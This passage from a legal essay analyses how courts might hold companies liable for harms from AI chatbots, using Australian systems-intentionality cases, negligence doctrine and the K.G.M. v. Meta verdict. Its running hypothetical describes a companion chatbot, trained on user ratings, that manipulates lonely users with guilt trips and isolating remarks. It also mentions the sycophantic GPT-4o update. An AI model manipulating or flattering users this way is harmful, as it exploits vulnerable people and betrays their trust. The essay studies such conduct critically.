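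score = 1 ÷ (1 + T/τ) × (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃)

T is the time or other resources that the method uses, and τ is a reference time that depends on the context. The three error rates cover failing to find the right records, misdescribing them (as a language model might when it summarizes them), and checking the result incorrectly. The formula assumes that these errors are independent. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method, and if that score passes a threshold, the company counts as able to know the fact.

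Suppose the companion company could use software to compare the chatbot's conversations with isolated users to its conversations with everyone else. The comparison takes one day, the reference time is four days, and the error rates are 10%, 5% and 5%. The first factor is 0.8 and the second is about 0.81, so the score is 0.65. If staff instead had to spend 36 days reading the conversations, the score could not exceed 0.1, even if they made no mistakes. With a threshold of 0.5, the company ought to have known about the manipulation if it had the software, but not if it had only the staff.

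These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If a court chose a reference time of half a day, the score with the software would fall to about 0.27, which would excuse the company. Perrier doesn't say how courts should set these values, and leaves the thresholds to future research. The paper also simulates two firms searching 62 invented documents, one with keyword search and the other with a language model. Perrier designed the simulation to produce clearly different results for the two firms, so it illustrates the formula but doesn't test whether courts would get better answers by using it.

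Perrier distinguishes actual knowledge from constructive knowledge. A company has actual knowledge only if it has run a reliable check. If it could have run one and didn't, it has constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats it as knowing what it should have found out. The companion company never ran the comparison, so a high score would show only constructive knowledge. That would help a negligence claim but would not satisfy a statute that requires actual knowledge. The D.C. Circuit rejected the pool of information in SAIC's case because it amounted to a loose kind of constructive knowledge. A high score doesn't prove wilful blindness either, because it measures how easy the check was, not whether anyone suspected what it would find.

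The measure also gives companies a reason not to buy better search tools, because those tools raise a company's score and so increase what it is supposed to know. Perrier responds with the example of a bank that refuses to install the fraud-detection software its competitors use, although it has the data and the staff to build its own. In Perrier's view, the bank has constructive knowledge of the fraud it missed. This seems fair, but it relies on a tool the bank never had, so a court would be asking what a reasonable bank would have bought, which is the ordinary question in negligence.

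The chatbot itself raises a harder question. In some sense it has learned who is susceptible, so perhaps the company knows this too.

The man with the notebook can look up an address, but nobody at the companion company can look inside the chatbot and read that 20,000 of its users are easily swayed. The chatbot has learned something more like a skill. A salesman may have a knack for picking out recently widowed customers without being able to say what he notices about them. His employer profits from the knack, but it would be odd to say that the employer knows which customers were recently widowed.

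The chatbot's skill also contains no information about whether users were harmed, which matters most in court. Its ratings recorded which replies pleased users at the time, not who later had a breakdown. Even if everything in the chatbot counted as the company's knowledge, that would not show the company knew it was hurting anyone.

The answer would change if the company turned the skill into something its staff could consult. Suppose engineers used the chatbot to score each user's emotional dependence and displayed the scores on a screen for the marketing team. That screen would work much like the notebook. If the marketing team relied on it to decide whom to target, the company could hardly deny knowing who its vulnerable users were, even if no employee could name them from memory.

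### The companion company and the GPT-4o release

A prosecutor who pooled what all four groups at the companion company knew would have good evidence that the company was aware of a serious risk. That evidence would not show that the company knew the chatbot was manipulating people, unless the complaints quoted enough of its replies to make that highly probable. In that case, some of the support staff might have known it without the researchers' help.

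Under the First Circuit's approach, the prosecutor would still need evidence of flagrant indifference if the offence required wilfulness. A few complaints lost in one week would not be enough, but a jury might well find flagrant indifference if the company had received hundreds of complaints over a year and had never given the support staff a way to report a safety problem. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, the jury could not combine what different employees knew, but in a case under a statute like the False Claims Act, it could treat the same year of unread complaints as evidence of reckless disregard. A prosecutor would therefore want much the same records in either court.

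The theory is even less useful in the case of GPT-4o. Before the release, OpenAI's staff and testers knew between them of a risk that nobody had measured. They did not know that the updated model was sycophantic, and combining what they knew would not have revealed it. The testers' unease had also reached the people who decided on the release, so an accuser could ask directly whether those people were careless to go ahead.

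## Reading a company's intention from its systems

Under the theory of systems intentionality, a court starts with what a company repeatedly does, rather than with what its employees knew or intended, individually or together. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, argues that a company has no mind apart from its systems of conduct, policies and practices. Under this theory, a court interprets the systems the company actually runs, which may differ from those in its handbook, and does not have to find a guilty employee first.

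### The cook and the recipe

Bant's usual illustration is a cook following a cake recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook has a general intention to bake and a specific intention to end up with a cake. This is true even if a food processor does the mixing or a helper folds in the flour while daydreaming.

A company's systems include its standard procedures, bonus schemes and software settings. Bant argues that a company always has a general intention to do what its system does, because people set up systems to coordinate conduct. A court decides separately whether the company also intends the results, by looking at how the system works. The court also presumes that the company knows the features its system needs to work, since otherwise the steps would have to come together by luck. If the company says it made a mistake, it has to show how the mistake happened.

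Missing steps count as part of a recipe. A cook who tries to make a cake and serves pancakes may have made a mistake. But if the cook serves pancakes every day and changes nothing, customers can fairly conclude that the cook means to make pancakes.

Collective knowledge adds up employees' states of mind, which Bant, in *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, regards as a pragmatic fix that works badly when software does most of the work. For example, some Australian financial companies ran software that kept collecting life-insurance premiums from customers who had died. At a public inquiry, one executive after another testified that they had not known, so adding together what they knew might produce very little. Bant looks at the software instead. A company that sells life insurance must know that its customers will die, since that is why they buy it. Its system was set to keep taking money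 until somebody intervened, and it had no working check to prompt anybody to do so. The companies carried on for years despite complaints, and Bant concludes that they took the money knowingly.

### Captain Cook College

The theory received its most important judicial support in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a case about a vocational college. The Australian government lent students the fees for vocational courses by paying the provider directly. Students then owed the government the fees plus 20%, which they repaid through the tax system once their income passed a threshold. The debt for each unit arose after its "census date", about two weeks in, so anyone who withdrew by then owed nothing for that unit.

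Productivity Partners traded as Captain Cook College and sold online diplomas for up to $20,000. It found students through agents, who earned a commission only if the student was still enrolled after the first census date. The agents therefore had a reason to sign up people who could not read well enough to study, who had no computer, or who did not realize they were taking on debt. Senate inquiries and news reports had already exposed such problems, and the college's managers knew about them.

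The college had two safeguards. About 48 hours after someone applied, when the agent was no longer with them, an admissions officer phoned to check that they understood the commitment and could do the course. Staff also monitored online participation in the first weeks and withdrew inactive students they could not reach. Around half of the students left before the census date.

Enrolments began to fall in April 2015. The agents complained that the process was "convoluted and difficult" and began sending students to other providers. On 7 September the college stopped phoning applicants and let the agents make the call instead. It also stopped withdrawing students who had disappeared. Its income from the loan scheme rose from AU$326,125 in August to about AU$18.9 million in December (Bant, 2024, *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*).

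The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the consumer regulator, sued the college for unconscionable conduct, meaning conduct so far outside accepted commercial standards that it offends conscience. More than 90% of the students completed no part of their course, and about 86% never logged in, according to the ACCC's *Captain Cook College appeal against systemic unconscionable conduct finding dismissed*.

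The regulator did not allege dishonesty, and the college argued that it had never intended for its agents to mislead anyone or for unsuitable people to enrol. All seven judges ruled against it, but their reasoning differed.

In a joint judgment quoted in part in barnoldlaw's *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024), Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot approved the trial judge's view that the case would have been "quite different" if the college had been trying to protect students and had misjudged how to do it. The college had instead changed its process to win back market share, knowing that more unsuitable students would enrol and stay enrolled.

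Justice Gordon relied on Bant's theory. She wrote that "systems are inherently purposive" and that companies think and act through them. The college knew what its safeguards were for, because it had used them against this risk. Dismantling them showed that it intended to profit at the students' expense, knowing what would happen to them.

Justice Edelman, who prefers the term "systems liability", accepted that the college may not have wanted misconduct or unsuitable students for their own sake, but concluded that it had chosen them as the means of making more money. This was a fair reading of how the new system worked. A college that stops withdrawing people who never log in can gain from the change only by keeping those people enrolled. Dropping the safeguards would have earned it very little if every student had been keen and able.

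In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Productivity Partners Pty Ltd* (2025), the trial judge ordered the college to pay $20 million for the enrolment system and its parent company to pay $10 million. Both had gone into administration, a form of insolvency, nearly three months earlier. The judge also ordered Blake Wills, the parent's chief operating officer and for a time the college's acting head, to pay $400,000 and barred him from managing a company for three years.

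### How far the ruling reaches

Bant says Justices Gordon and Edelman adopted the approach, and argues that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones endorsed the relevant part of Justice Gordon's reasoning. That would make four of the seven judges, but Bant also calls the endorsement "necessarily partial and constrained" because the judges were deciding only the issues in that case.

Two days after the ruling, Bant (2024) suggested in an email to other scholars, *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, that the reasoning could apply across civil and criminal law. There is some support for this, since Justice Edelman described the ban on unconscionable conduct as reflecting a more general principle, and three public inquiries into Australian casinos had already applied the theory. However, unconscionability is a flexible standard, and the judges could weigh knowledge, intention and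 foreseeability together. A criminal court often has to find intention or knowledge as a separate element, beyond reasonable doubt. The judges did not have to decide whether a company's systems alone could meet that requirement.

The college was also an easy case because its managers knew about both the agents' misconduct and the unsuitable students. Like the Bank of New England, it could have lost under older rules. Wills was personally liable, and the court attributed what he knew and did to the parent company in the traditional way.

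Bant describes an earlier case that comes closer to a company in which nobody in charge knew the details. Empower was another college funded by the loan scheme. The regulator did not allege that any officer knew about any specific instance of misconduct, and recruiters had no script telling them what to say. But Empower had aimed its marketing at disadvantaged communities, paid for some of the laptops that recruiters gave away as inducements, paid those recruiters by commission and left them almost untrained. The judge found that its system "reflected a callous indifference" to consumer protection. Bant accepts that indifference is closer to recklessness than to purpose.

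### Corporate culture and failure to prevent

Under section 12.3 of Australia's federal Criminal Code, a company already counts as having the intention, knowledge or recklessness required for an offence if it authorized or permitted the offence, even tacitly. Prosecutors can prove the authorization or permission by showing that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The culture of one part of a company can be enough, so a chatbot company with a conscientious safety department might still be guilty because of the culture of its growth team.

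Bant offers systems intentionality to make the provision usable, because "culture" is a vague word. A court can read a bonus scheme or a complaints log more easily than it can observe an attitude. The theory would also help with automation, because the Code attributes an act to a company when an employee, agent or officer does it, and a chatbot is none of these. Bant agrees that software can't be an agent in its own right, and treats it as part of what the company itself does.

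The UK Parliament has created some offences that do not depend on the company's state of mind. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone who works for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Since September 2025, a similar offence has made large organisations liable for fraud by their staff and agents unless they prove that they had reasonable procedures to prevent it. In effect, a company commits a crime by lacking proper procedures, but only if somebody then commits the bribery or fraud. So if a chatbot tells a customer something false and no human was dishonest, nobody has committed the fraud that the company was supposed to prevent.

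Under these offences, a company with no safeguards is guilty of failing to prevent someone else's crime. Bant would often judge the company more harshly. If it runs a system that is bound to cause harm, and leaves out any way of noticing or correcting the harm, a court can treat the omission as the company's choice. If the company carries on as the harm mounts, the court can call the misconduct deliberate. The distinction matters because a company would usually rather look inept than dishonest. In the scandal over fees and premiums, the head of the inquiry criticized the financial regulator for tending to accept explanations based on mistake and carelessness.

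The argument is strong when a company has removed a safeguard, because somebody must have decided to remove it. It is weaker when nobody thought of the safeguard, since an oversight can leave the same gap as a choice. Bant would make the company explain the gap, and would find the explanation harder to believe each time the harm recurs. That is sensible in a civil case. In a criminal trial, making the defendant prove its mistake would conflict with the usual rule that the prosecution must prove guilt. Bant's article on public responsibility mentions only an "evidential onus", which is easier to defend. The company would have to produce some evidence of a mistake, and the prosecution would then have to disprove the mistake.

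### Whether a training pipeline is a system of conduct

A company that trains a chatbot on its users' ratings repeatedly collects the ratings, trains on them, checks the result and releases the new version, in that order. This is clearly a system of conduct in Bant's sense, which includes "automated and algorithmic tools". The software has no intentions of its own, but its settings and parameters are evidence of what the company prefers. The law firm Sparke Helmore, in *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, warns businesses, many of which now use AI chatbots, that courts can find a company's intentions in the design of its systems.

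It is harder to say what the company intends by running the pipeline. An accuser could point out that the company chose the reward signal, measured its results and kept using it round after round. Bant reserves the term "systems error" for a system that fails to run according to its terms, as when somebody presses the wrong button or makes a coding mistake. In a 2022 case that Bant cites, a judge accepted that a coding error had led a financial company to charge fees for no service, though the company was more to blame because it had not caught the error. The companion company's training worked as designed, and ratings went up. The company might reply that its real aim was a helpful chatbot, but Bant would have the court judge the system as the company ran it, whatever its stated purpose.

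A better argument for the defence is that Bant's reason for presuming knowledge fits machine learning badly. A cook has to know the steps of a recipe for it to work. The same was true of Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government introduced in 2016 to recover overpaid welfare. It divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight. Many people on welfare have irregular earnings, so the scheme was certain to demand money that people did not owe. Bant can fairly say that anyone who understood the scheme's design could see this.

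But nobody could tell from a reward signal that the chatbot would tell lonely users their friends did not understand them. Training is useful because it finds steps that its designers did not supply, so it can succeed without the company knowing what those steps are. A company that says it did not know them is therefore not claiming that the system succeeded by luck.

Suppose a cook owns a machine that changes the soup slightly every night and keeps any change that leads more diners to finish their bowls. After a few months, the soup is so salty that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The cook meant to run the machine and wanted empty bowls, but that doesn't show the cook wanted salty soup. A cook who never tasted the soup was careless, but one who left the machine on after tasting it, or after hearing that diners were collapsing, is much more to blame.

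A court's answer will also depend on how it describes the system. A company that is "training on ratings" intends to get high ratings. If the court instead describes the company as "earning ratings by making lonely people feel needed", the description already includes the intention to manipulate. Bant says the description's level of generality should suit the legal issue, which leaves both sides plenty of room to argue for the description that helps them.

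The result could also depend on which judge's approach applies. Justice Edelman spoke of systems that a company builds with the authority of the senior people who control it. Training on ratings would probably meet that condition at the companion company, because an executive approves each release. The habit of leaving complaints unread probably would not, because no senior person set it up. Bant considers the condition too narrow because it would let a company disown any practice that its directors had avoided noticing. He prefers Justice Gordon's view that a system can develop through practice without formal approval.

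### Before and after the complaints

Before any complaints arrive, the companion company can explain itself fairly well. Its records would show that it chose ratings as a measure of quality and never told the chatbot to cling to anyone. Unlike the college, it has not removed a safeguard.

The evidence against the company at this stage is the design as a whole. A company that sells emotional support can expect lonely customers. It rewards the chatbot for pleasing them without checking how it does so, much as Empower paid untrained recruiters by results. But far fewer people know that a chatbot trained on ratings might manipulate customers than know that a salesman on commission might. As experiments like those of Williams and colleagues become better known, ignorance will be a weaker excuse. A court might find that the company was indifferent to its users' welfare, but it would struggle to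 find that the company meant to manipulate them.

The complaints change the answer, even if the executive never sees them. Under *respondeat superior* or section 250, much depends on who read them and what that person could do about them. On Bant's approach, how a company handles complaints is part of its system. If the companion company files them away and retrains the chatbot on the same ratings the following week, it is like the cook who keeps serving pancakes. A few ambiguous complaints would not be enough to infer intention, but if hundreds arrived over several rounds of training, the company would need a very good explanation.

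Bant treats a prompt correction as evidence that the original result was a mistake. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update therefore counts in its favour, even though staff already knew about the general risk.

But fixing individual cases may not be enough. Captain Cook College's recruiters treated four students unconscionably, and an appeal court held that this was not the college's own wrong, because the college withdrew the students and cancelled their debts once it learned what had happened. The Federal Court of Australia recounts that the college was still liable for its enrolment system as a whole. By analogy, apologizing to everyone who complained and resetting their chatbots would not excuse the companion company if it kept training the chatbot on the same signal for everyone else.

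The company's reason for keeping the signal also matters. Suppose that after the complaints the engineers try a different reward signal, and the manipulation stops. On the figures assumed earlier, the share of susceptible users who stay falls from 90% to 60%, so the company keeps 6,000 fewer of its 20,000 susceptible users. If the executive goes back to the old signal to keep those 6,000 people, manipulation is how the company keeps them, and Justice Edelman's reasoning about means applies directly.

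She might instead go back to it because the new signal made the chatbot noticeably worse for the other 980,000 users. The manipulation would then be a side effect that she knew about and accepted. Justice Gordon's reasoning might still support a finding that the company intended to profit at the susceptible users' expense, but the executive could truthfully say that the company gained nothing it wanted from manipulating them. In neither case would it help her to say that she had never thought of the chatbot's pleas as manipulation, because the judges held that Wills had to know only what the college was doing, not that it was unconscionable.

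## Negligence and the foreseeable effects of a reward signal

A user who sues the companion company for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, but not what anyone there wanted or knew. Duty is the easiest of the four to establish, and causation is usually the hardest.

### Duty and the kind of harm

California law generally requires people to take ordinary care not to injure others, and judges make exceptions only for clear reasons of policy. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Carolyn Kuhl, the Los Angeles Superior Court judge in charge of several thousand suits against social-media companies, applied this rule to the companies. She cited a case in which a pedestrian tripped over a badly parked electric scooter just after twilight. An appeals court held that the firm renting out the scooters through an app owed the pedestrian a duty of care, since it could track its scooters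 and knew they were hard to see in the dark. Kuhl concluded that platforms likewise owe their users a duty not to harm them through the way they design and run their services.

The platforms objected that a duty to prevent addiction would have no limit. They cited a case in which a casino was not held liable to a gambler who had asked it to keep him out. Kuhl answered that nobody had accused the casino of manipulating him to keep him playing. On that reasoning, manipulation strengthens the case for a duty, and a company that sells emotional support to lonely people could hardly argue that it owed them no duty of care.

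Foreseeability matters most when a judge decides whether to make an exception to the general duty. The judge asks whether that kind of conduct could foreseeably cause that kind of harm. Kuhl cited a California Supreme Court decision that an employer should have foreseen that workers might carry asbestos fibres home and endanger their families, because it could have learned of the risk from federal workplace standards. The employer did not have to foresee who would fall ill.

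Likewise, nobody at the companion company had to foresee that the chatbot would tell users it suffers when they leave. It is enough that a reasonable developer would have expected training on approval to make a chatbot exploit some lonely users and cause some of them psychological harm. Developers now have notice of this risk from published experiments on feedback-driven manipulation and OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update, much as the employer had notice from the workplace standards. A developer could plead ignorance far more easily in 2023 than it can today, and the plea will become harder to sustain as more studies are published.

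Negligence also reduces the advantage of staying ignorant, because a court can expect a company without researchers to foresee the same harms as a rival that has them.

### What reasonable care would have cost

To decide whether a company breached its duty, a court can compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. The judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

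B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Jurors rarely see the formula, but it is a useful way to make "reasonable" more precise.

In the companion example, 20 people suffer serious harm. If a court values each injury at $2 million, the total is $40 million. Testing the chatbot for manipulation would cost the company $5 million, and ending training on users' ratings would cost it $10 million. Together these steps would prevent 80% of the harm, or $32 million. Since they would cost the company only $15 million, it is negligent if it takes neither.

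A further step, such as paying counsellors to review conversations with isolated users, might cost $12 million and prevent another $4 million of harm. The company does not have to take it, because its cost should be compared with the harm that this step alone would prevent, not with the original $40 million. After the first two steps, four people on average still suffer serious harm, and they bear the remaining $8 million of harm themselves.

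These sums include the 20 injuries as if the company could have known about them in advance. Before release, it could only have estimated the probability, p, that training on ratings would teach the chatbot to exploit lonely people. Suppose the company tests first and drops the ratings only if the tests find manipulation. It expects to spend $5 million plus p × $10 million, and to prevent harm worth p × $32 million. If the tests are reliable, care is worth its cost once p exceeds 5/22, or about 23%. A simpler $500,000 test would lower the threshold to about 2%.

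The exact value of p is unknown, because the experiments show that such behaviour can emerge but not how often it does. But 2% is a low threshold for a company whose own researchers know of the danger, so failing to run a cheap test would be much harder to defend than keeping the ratings. Once hundreds of complaints arrive, p is far above both thresholds.

Courts would also have to decide which of the company's costs count. On the figures assumed earlier, 6,000 susceptible users stay only because the chatbot manipulates them. If each pays $100 a year, $600,000 of the company's $10 million loss is money it earns by manipulation, and a judge could reasonably refuse to weigh that against the victims' injuries. Excluding it would not change the result here, but it could in a closer case.

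Courts treat industry habit as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence. The company might argue that nobody else in the industry runs such tests, and in April 2025 that would have had some force, since none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. But in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radio sets at the time, but Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" behind the available technology.

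That approach suits chatbot companies, whose practices are new and mostly voluntary. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Industry practice can also help claimants. OpenAI has promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, and if other developers do the same, a company that does not will look careless by the industry's standard.

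### Proving that the chatbot did it

A claimant must usually show that she would more likely than not have escaped injury if the company had taken care. Suppose the court knows which 20 people the chatbot harmed. Each can argue that the missing precautions would have had an 80% chance of preventing her injury, so all 20 could win, and the company would pay $40 million although its carelessness caused only about $32 million of the harm. If the precautions would have prevented only 40% of the injuries, none of the 20 could win on that probability alone.

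The court would not know who the 20 are, because some lonely people would have breakdowns even without the chatbot. If 60 of the 20,000 susceptible users would have had one anyway, the court would see 80 breakdowns, and the chance that the chatbot caused any particular one would be only one in four. Each claimant would therefore need evidence about her own case. She may have unusually good evidence, because the company's records could show what the chatbot said to her and when, and whether she stopped answering her brother's calls the following week.

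The company can also dispute that the ratings caused the chatbot's behavior. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy they measured was present before preference training, so the company might say that its chatbot would have clung to lonely users even without the ratings. OpenAI reported no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from its other changes. The company could retrain the chatbot without the ratings and compare the two versions, but a claimant could not do this without the company's data and computers. Hilbert lists proving fault inside an opaque model as one of four gaps in existing law.

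A claimant can avoid much of this problem by suing over the failure to check. Comparing the chatbot's conversations with isolated users to its conversations with everyone else would have revealed the guilt trips, whichever stage of training produced them, and would not have required examining the model's internals. Hilbert notes that auditors already measure AI systems from the outside, and cites an analysis of 151 audits in which roughly 8–10% of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful. The claimant would still have to show that the company would have fixed what it found, and that the fix would have helped her.

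Finally, she must have suffered a kind of damage that courts compensate. A breakdown should qualify. English courts generally require a recognised psychiatric illness, and Kuhl noted that the young people before her alleged eating disorders and self-harm, not just distress. So the other 19,980 susceptible users, who may have lost friends and many evenings to the chatbot, would probably get no compensation. The sums above also leave out their losses, and so understate the value of taking care.

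### K.G.M. v. Meta

The leading test of these ideas is a lawsuit against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap by a young woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. and called Kaley by her lawyers. According to Fortune (2026), she said she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and told the jury that as a child she was on social media "all day long". Her diagnoses included anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. Her case was the first of its kind to reach a jury, and lawyers on both sides treated it as a test for thousands of others.

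Her lawyers attacked features meant to keep people using the platforms, such as Instagram's infinite scroll, which never reaches the bottom of the page, and YouTube's autoplay, which starts the next video by itself. The complaint that covers all the cases in the Los Angeles proceeding also alleges that platforms hand out rewards such as likes at unpredictable intervals, because irregular rewards form stronger habits than regular ones.

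Kuhl had already dismissed the claims for defective products in 2023, partly because the legal tests assume that a product is static, while a platform changes in response to each user. She thought negligence fitted better because it depends on what the companies did.

The companies' main defence was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as publishers of what other people post. Kuhl relied on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which parents said that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. A federal appeals court let the claim go ahead because Snap could have made its filter safer without changing anything its users posted. Kuhl reasoned that infinite scroll could also harm a child whatever she was watching. Meta argued that the scroll had merely led K.G.M. to watch other people's content.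 Kuhl replied in *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al* (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025) that there was evidence the feature itself had hurt K.G.M. She rejected a defence based on free speech for similar reasons.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls the distinction between design and content "illusory" in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, and predicts that claimants will always choose to sue over design. He has a point, since an endless scroll of dull posts probably wouldn't hook anyone. But the danger of the speed filter also depended on more than its design, because it was harmless to people who weren't driving. A company can be careless in how it delivers something even if the danger also depends on what it delivers.

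The defendants also argued that many things could have caused K.G.M.'s illness. TikTok's owner said her problems began before she used its app, and Snap pointed to other documented causes. Kuhl left causation to the jury, which had to decide whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, even if it was not the only cause. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) reports that she also let 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts testify. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google as defendants.

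The jury heard about a month of argument and evidence, including testimony from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. After deliberating for nine days, it found both companies negligent on 25 March 2026. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), the jury answered that Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, and that it failed to give the warnings a reasonable operator would have given. K.G.M.'s mother had testified that she learned of the dangers from a television programme long after her daughter started using the apps.

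The jury set compensation at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). Daily Journal also reports that jurors split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on damages. A California civil jury needs at least nine votes to decide. The *Verdict Form* for damages had lines only for Meta and YouTube, whose shares had to total 100%, so the 70–30 split shows how jurors compared the two companies but not how much of K.G.M.'s illness they blamed on anything else.

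On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of its content (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and says teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Google said it would appeal too. An appeals court could still reject Kuhl's reading of Section 230.

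Meta's share, $4.2 million, is less than its revenue in an average 15 minutes of 2024. The other cases matter more. Sunil counts more than 3,300 in the California courts and around 2,400 in a federal court, and if a tenth of them ended the same way, the companies would owe about $3.4 billion. That outcome is far from certain. Daily Journal reports that the next test plaintiff, a boy from Florida, dropped his claim against Meta without payment days before jury selection. Kuhl had set three more test trials to begin on 28 October.

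K.G.M.'s case differs from the companion example because people designed infinite scroll and knew what it would do on the screen, while nobody at the companion company wrote the guilt trips. A claimant against the companion company would have to sue over the decisions people did make, such as choosing ratings as a reward signal and releasing the chatbot without checking what it had learned.

Second, K.G.M.'s lawyers had to keep the content out of the case, but with a chatbot the words are the harm. This weakens the Section 230 defence, because the chatbot produces the words rather than another user. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have already rejected that defence for chatbots. Free speech, however, becomes a more serious obstacle. Hilbert describes a suit over the companion chatbot Character.AI in which the judge was "not prepared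 to hold", at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Other judges may disagree, which is another reason to sue over the training and the missing tests.

### From carelessness to conscious disregard

Punitive damages are meant to punish, so California requires more than negligence for them. The claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. Malice includes despicable conduct with "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's rights or safety, even without a wish to hurt anyone. This form of malice resembles recklessness in the *Model Penal Code*.

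The jury therefore found two levels of fault in the same conduct. It could find negligence if Meta and Google should have known of the danger, but it could award punitive damages only if convinced that people at the companies knew of it and carried on. K.G.M.'s lawyers offered internal documents in which executives discussed the addictive effects of their products on children, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*. In June, Kuhl upheld the punitive award against Meta on the ground that its operation of Instagram involved "willful and conscious disregard" for minors' safety. K.G.M.'s lawyers quote the passage in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026).

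California also limits whose disregard can make a company liable for punitive damages. A company must compensate people for the carelessness of its ordinary employees, but under *California Jury Instruction CACI 3947 Punitive Damages*, it pays punitive damages only if its "officers, directors, or managing agents" acted with malice, approved an employee's misconduct, or employed someone they knew to be unfit. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the state's supreme court limited managing agents to employees whose decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Joy Slagel vs Liberty Mutual Insurance Company et al* (2026), a judge agreed that a jury's punitive award could not stand, partly because there was no evidence of misconduct by a managing agent.

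So California has a broad rule for compensation and a narrow one for punishment, and the narrow rule resembles the old search in English law for a company's directing mind. Meta's lawyers had a harder task than Liberty Mutual's, because Zuckerberg and Mosseri were plainly senior enough to count under the narrow rule. The verdict form did not require jurors to name anyone, so it does not show whose conduct persuaded them.

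The companion company's exposure to punitive damages depends on what the executive knows. While the complaints sit unread in the support office, the company may be negligent, but nobody senior has consciously disregarded anything. Once the support supervisor emails her a summary, she knows what the chatbot is doing. If she has enough authority to be a managing agent and leaves the chatbot running, the company risks punitive damages for everyone the chatbot harms from then on.

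This gives a company some reason to keep its senior people uninformed, although it would still have to pay compensation. The strength of that reason depends on how many victims sue. If only five of the 20 sued, the company would pay $10 million in compensation, less than the $15 million that care would have cost. If the jury doubled the award, as it did for K.G.M., the company would owe $20 million, more than the cost of care.

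A company that wrote out this calculation and chose to pay the victims would give them strong evidence of conscious disregard. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, because there was evidence that managers knew of the danger and put off cheap repairs to save money. Courts also weigh costs against injuries, but they do it to decide how much care a company owed its customers, which Ford's managers were not trying to find out. A chatbot company that records why it rejected a $12 million step that would have prevented $4 million of harm is in a much better position, although a jury may still dislike seeing the memo.

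### A statutory duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, argues that Congress should write the duty into statute by requiring chatbot developers and deployers to prevent and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. Companies would have to show reasonable care by testing their chatbots for risks to minors and publishing the results. No federal law specifically requires such tests now. The group cites leaked documents indicating that Meta trained chatbots to start conversations themselves to bring users back and keep them.

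Since Kuhl found a duty of care in ordinary California law, the statute's main benefit would be to make companies test before anyone is hurt. Under the common law, the companion company can skip the $5 million test and hope that nobody sues, but the proposal would make skipping it a breach in itself. Other developers and future claimants could also learn from published results what was foreseeable. Parts of the EU's AI Act take a similar preventive approach.

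Bankruptcy is another good reason not to rely on lawsuits alone. People with claims against a bankrupt company often recover only part of what it owes them, while others may go on using its technology. Character.AI, which faces claims that its chatbots contributed to several teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million.

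The proposal protects only minors, and the lonely users in the companion example may well be adults. Courts applying its central phrase, "reasonably foreseeable", would face the same argument about how broadly to describe the harm. A company could also pass every required test and miss a behaviour that appears with only 2% of users, unless the rules require testers to look at vulnerable groups separately. Testing rules work best if they name what to test for, but legislators can name only the dangers that somebody has already noticed.

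### Harm that remains after reasonable care

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. The companion company raises the same problem on a small scale, because even if it tests its chatbot and drops the ratings, an average of four people still suffer serious harm and receive no compensation.

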